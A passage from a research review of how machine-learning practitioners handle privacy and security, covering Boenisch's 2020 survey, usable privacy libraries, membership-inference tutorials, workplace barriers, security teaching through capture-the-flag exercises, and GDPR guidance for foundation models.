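| Easier tools, better documentation and working code examples | Very few respondents had used any of the eight libraries |
| An authority that certifies third-party services | Some respondents left protection entirely to their cloud provider |
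| Automated detection of attacks and defence against them | Many respondents did not know the threats or the defences |
| Precise legal guidelines, with practitioners involved in writing the rules | Respondents were unsure how to apply the GDPR to ML |
| More university teaching, as one step among several | Only 30% had learned about ML security at university |

The survey recorded what respondents knew and used in 2020. This can reveal a gap, but the survey did not test whether any of these recommendations would close it.

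The case for easier tools rests largely on earlier studies of ordinary software developers. Boenisch and colleagues cite a study of 11 Java developers by Nadi and colleagues, in which simple programming interfaces and good documentation helped people write more secure code. They also cite a laboratory study in which Jain and Lindqvist nudged developers towards privacy-preserving choices by giving them suitable interfaces. Developers tend to follow code examples very closely, so secure examples can help a lot. But Naiakshina and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, warn that a good interface is not enough if developers have to switch the security on themselves.

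It is also unclear how well these results carry over to ML. Training a model with differential privacy limits how far any one record can change the model and then adds random noise. More noise protects people better but usually makes the predictions worse. An encryption library can choose safe settings for its users, but the right amount of noise depends on the data and the purpose. A developer who closely follows a code example may copy its noise setting even where it doesn't suit the data.

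### Boenisch's library and tutorials

Boenisch worked on an easier tool herself. From April to July 2021, shortly before the survey paper appeared, she ran a software project at Freie Universität Berlin in which final-year bachelor's and master's students wrote code to her requirements. In *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2021), she describes the goal as a library that would let ML practitioners who are not privacy experts test their own neural networks. It would also give security staff who are not ML experts an impression of how private a model is.

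The library estimates leakage by attacking the model. Freie Universität Berlin's course listing, *Implementation Project* (2021), names three kinds of attack: reconstructing training data, recovering particular attributes of a record, and finding out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference). Neither description mentions the survey or reports a trial with the practitioners the library was for.

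Boenisch also wrote tutorials on inversion attacks, membership inference and differential privacy. In *Attacks against Machine Learning Privacy (Part 2)* (2021), she explains membership inference using the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments. The model is trained only on cancer patients' records, so anyone who can tell that a person's record was used learns that the person has cancer.

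The attack works because models often behave differently on data they have seen before. Boenisch demonstrated this with a simple image classifier that was prone to fitting its training pictures too closely. Given one training picture and one the model had never seen, the attack would pick out the training picture about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among pictures the classifier got wrong, the figure rose to 69%. The classifier rarely misclassified its training pictures, so a mistake was a sign that a picture was new to it.

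Her tutorial came with complete working code, as the survey paper recommends. It also gives some support to the guess in that paper that poor usability kept practitioners away from the libraries. Boenisch used TensorFlow Privacy, the best-known library in the survey, and complained that its developers had completely changed the interface for these attacks without changing the version number. She had to read the library's source code to find out what data the attack needed. By December 2021 she found the interface more stable. This is one user's experience, but she was a specialist, and a newcomer would probably have struggled more.

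### Do practitioners manage with privacy tools?

Studies with the intended users are better evidence than one expert's complaints. In *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018), Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues tested PSI, a tool for publishing statistics about sensitive datasets. PSI is meant to let researchers use differential privacy without expertise in computer science, statistics or privacy. The test revealed confusing features, which the team then improved. This supports the survey authors' advice to study what practitioners need, although PSI does not train neural networks.

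*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) presents a searchable registry of 21 real uses of differential privacy and a study of how 16 practitioners would use it. A registry could help practitioners choose settings by showing them what others had done in similar cases. But the study was exploratory, and all 16 participants already worked with differential privacy, whereas most of the 2020 survey's respondents did not know the method.

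The 24 practitioners interviewed for *Lessons Learned* (2022) were closer to the survey's respondents in this respect. They worked at nine organisations that had not deployed differential privacy for their internal data analysis, and only two had any familiarity with it, none of it technical. The low figure is unsurprising, because the researchers deliberately chose organisations that did not use the method. It does show that a better interface would achieve little by itself in such places, since hardly anyone there would know to look for the tool. *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023) adds that earlier user studies had mostly covered the people whose data needs protection and the developers of the software, and had paid less attention to non-experts who share and analyse sensitive data.

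Developers have since built more libraries. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), the designers of Opacus, a library for the popular PyTorch toolkit, aimed for usability and performance. Users attach its privacy component to a standard training procedure, so they do not have to write their own. *JAX-Privacy* also compares how many training examples different libraries process per second. Speed may affect whether a team adopts a library, but it does not show that the team will choose suitable settings.

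### Employers give little reason to learn

An easy-to-use tool does not help practitioners who have no reason to look for one. In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about the barriers to using defences. They recruited through Upwork, a platform for freelancers, paid $89 for a 90-minute interview, and did not mention security or privacy beforehand. Their recruitment was therefore less likely than the 2020 survey's to attract people who already cared about the subject.

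Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on ML, and only one had implemented a defence against them. Participants mostly learned what their projects, employers or courses required, which almost never included such attacks. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Only one participant, who worked in the defence sector, recalled being assigned a task that took attacks on ML into account. Even there, clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it.

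Practitioners who learned about the attacks would still have faced obstacles at work. Nobody had clearly assigned responsibility for protecting the models, and several participants said it belonged to security staff, web developers or the company's owner. One said tight schedules left "no time nor energy" for defences. Another said a bank would not accept a less accurate model, because errors would cost it money.

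The interviews support part of the case for better tools. None of the 21 interviewees knew of any toolkit for attacks on ML, and many said they would look for defences in the libraries and cloud platforms they already used. A defence built into a popular library could reach people who would never search for a separate one. Mink and colleagues recommend this, but because it would not settle who is responsible for security or give a team more time, they also advise companies to name someone responsible, set aside time for security checks and support "champions", enthusiastic colleagues who promote security within a team. The evidence for champions comes from ordinary software development, so, like the evidence for usable tools, it may not apply to ML.

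None of the interview participants monitored their models for attacks, though some tracked accuracy or checked whether incoming data had changed. Such checks might catch a poisoning attack that badly damages a model, but they could easily miss an evasion attack that alters a few inputs. Mink and colleagues suggest starting with lightweight monitoring because it does not make the model less accurate, but they note that recording users' queries can also create a privacy risk.

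The interviews show that employers could leave practitioners with no reason to use even a good tool. The sample was small and mostly young and male, so the interviews cannot establish how common each obstacle is.

### Teaching about attacks

Boenisch and colleagues were cautious about university teaching. They found no significant link between a respondent's degree and awareness, and suggested that universities had introduced relevant courses too recently for the effect to show. They also cited a study of Python developers by Acar and colleagues, which found no significant difference between students and professionals in the security of their code. Each additional year of experience, however, raised the likelihood of a secure solution by about 5%. Neither result shows what a course on ML security would achieve, because a degree may not include one.

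Boenisch taught master's seminars on ML and IT security in 2020 and on trustworthy ML in 2022, according to her website's *Sitemap*. The 2022 seminar covered attacks during and after training, model theft, privacy attacks, differential privacy, fairness and federated learning. In the abstract of her lecture *Bringing Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Methods into Real-World Use*, she stressed that privacy tools protect people only if practitioners use them in the right situation and with the right settings. Teaching would therefore still matter even if the tools became easier to use.

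Three participants in Mink and colleagues' study had learned about attacks on ML in university courses. All three could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Two of the courses had relied heavily on research papers, which several participants found hard to understand or apply. Mink and colleagues recommend teaching defences as well as attacks, and starting with undergraduates, because one survey found that 38% of ML practitioners have only an undergraduate degree. Tutorials like Boenisch's avoid some of the difficulty of research papers, but practitioners have to find them and want to follow them up. Several participants had heard of the attacks only through blogs, podcasts or social media, and none of the 21 had gone on from a blog to study the subject in depth.

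Kakkad and colleagues tried a more practical method with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They used capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants solve a security puzzle to reveal a hidden code. In the first exercise, a model learned from its users, and students fed it sentences until it was at least 80% confident about each of six test cases. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake one product for another. Students had 15 minutes for each exercise.

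Twelve of the 15 students solved the first exercise and none solved the second, so nobody completed the actual attack. Afterwards, more students disagreed that ML and security are unrelated, and more thought such exercises were a good way to learn about ML, but slightly fewer thought they were a good way to learn about security. Kakkad and colleagues had no comparison group and measured opinions, not knowledge. They had also advertised for "security or CTF [capture the flag] enthusiasts". Ten of the students specialised in information security and only two in AI, so the results are weak evidence of how the exercises would work for ML practitioners without an interest in security.

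For the same paper, Kakkad and colleagues gave a ten-minute online survey to 12 professionals they had recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university alumni network. Five had come across security weaknesses in ML projects, and some recommended training ML engineers. None mentioned capture-the-flag exercises as a way to keep up with threats. Kakkad and colleagues report a link between a cybersecurity education and concern about attacks, and they use it to argue for more security teaching.

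Their own figures do not support that link. The table behind it shows how relevant participants considered security to ML. Only one of the seven with a cybersecurity education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one, so the difference runs the other way. The reported value of .035 is also not a p-value. It is the probability of getting exactly that table by chance, whereas a p-value also includes every other table that is equally or less likely. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 participants have the education, and 57 of them produce such a table:

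p = 57 / 792 ≈ .07

This p-value is above the usual threshold of .05. The error is larger for privacy education, where Kakkad and colleagues report .001, but their own formula gives .18 and the full p-value is about .73. A survey of only 12 people could not have settled the question either way. The paper also describes the 2020 study as interviews with 72 participants, when it was an online questionnaire with 83.

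### Legal guidance and Privacy4FMs

Boenisch and her co-authors wanted guidelines as precise as those for secure app development. They admitted that writing them would be difficult, because research on ML security and privacy allowed concrete advice on only a small share of the issues.

Regulators have since published more detailed material. The EDPB's *AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025) covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It traces how data flows through different kinds of service and sets out who has which role under the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. That is closer to what respondents needed than a general rule about personal data. But guidance can only explain existing law, and some researchers think the law itself is the problem. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026) calls existing privacy frameworks, including the GDPR,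 "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks.

In 2025 the European Research Council awarded Boenisch about €1.5 million over five years for Privacy4FMs, her current project on foundation models. Developers train these models on a vast body of data and then adapt them with a smaller, more specialised set, and the models can leak information from both. Boenisch wants to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy that covers both stages. She also plans auditing tools, which she told Theobald (2025), in *Protecting Against Data Leaks in Large AI Models*, will link technical risks, such as the success rate of an attack, directly to privacy risks under the GDPR.

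By late 2026, neither CISPA's *Privacy4FMS* page nor the EU's record of the grant, CORDIS's *Privacy preservation throughout foundational model training*, listed any results or described the project as a response to the survey. In the 2025 self-portrait, Boenisch still cites the survey on low awareness and plans tools for checking GDPR compliance, but mentions no plans for a new study of practitioners.

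An auditing tool of this kind could help apply the EDPB's test, which is whether the chance of extracting personal data from a model is insignificant. The test sets no numerical threshold, so someone would still have to decide whether, for example, the 59% in Boenisch's tutorial is close enough to guessing. Some people can also be more exposed than the average suggests, as the 69% for misclassified pictures shows. Even if one attack fails, a better one may succeed.
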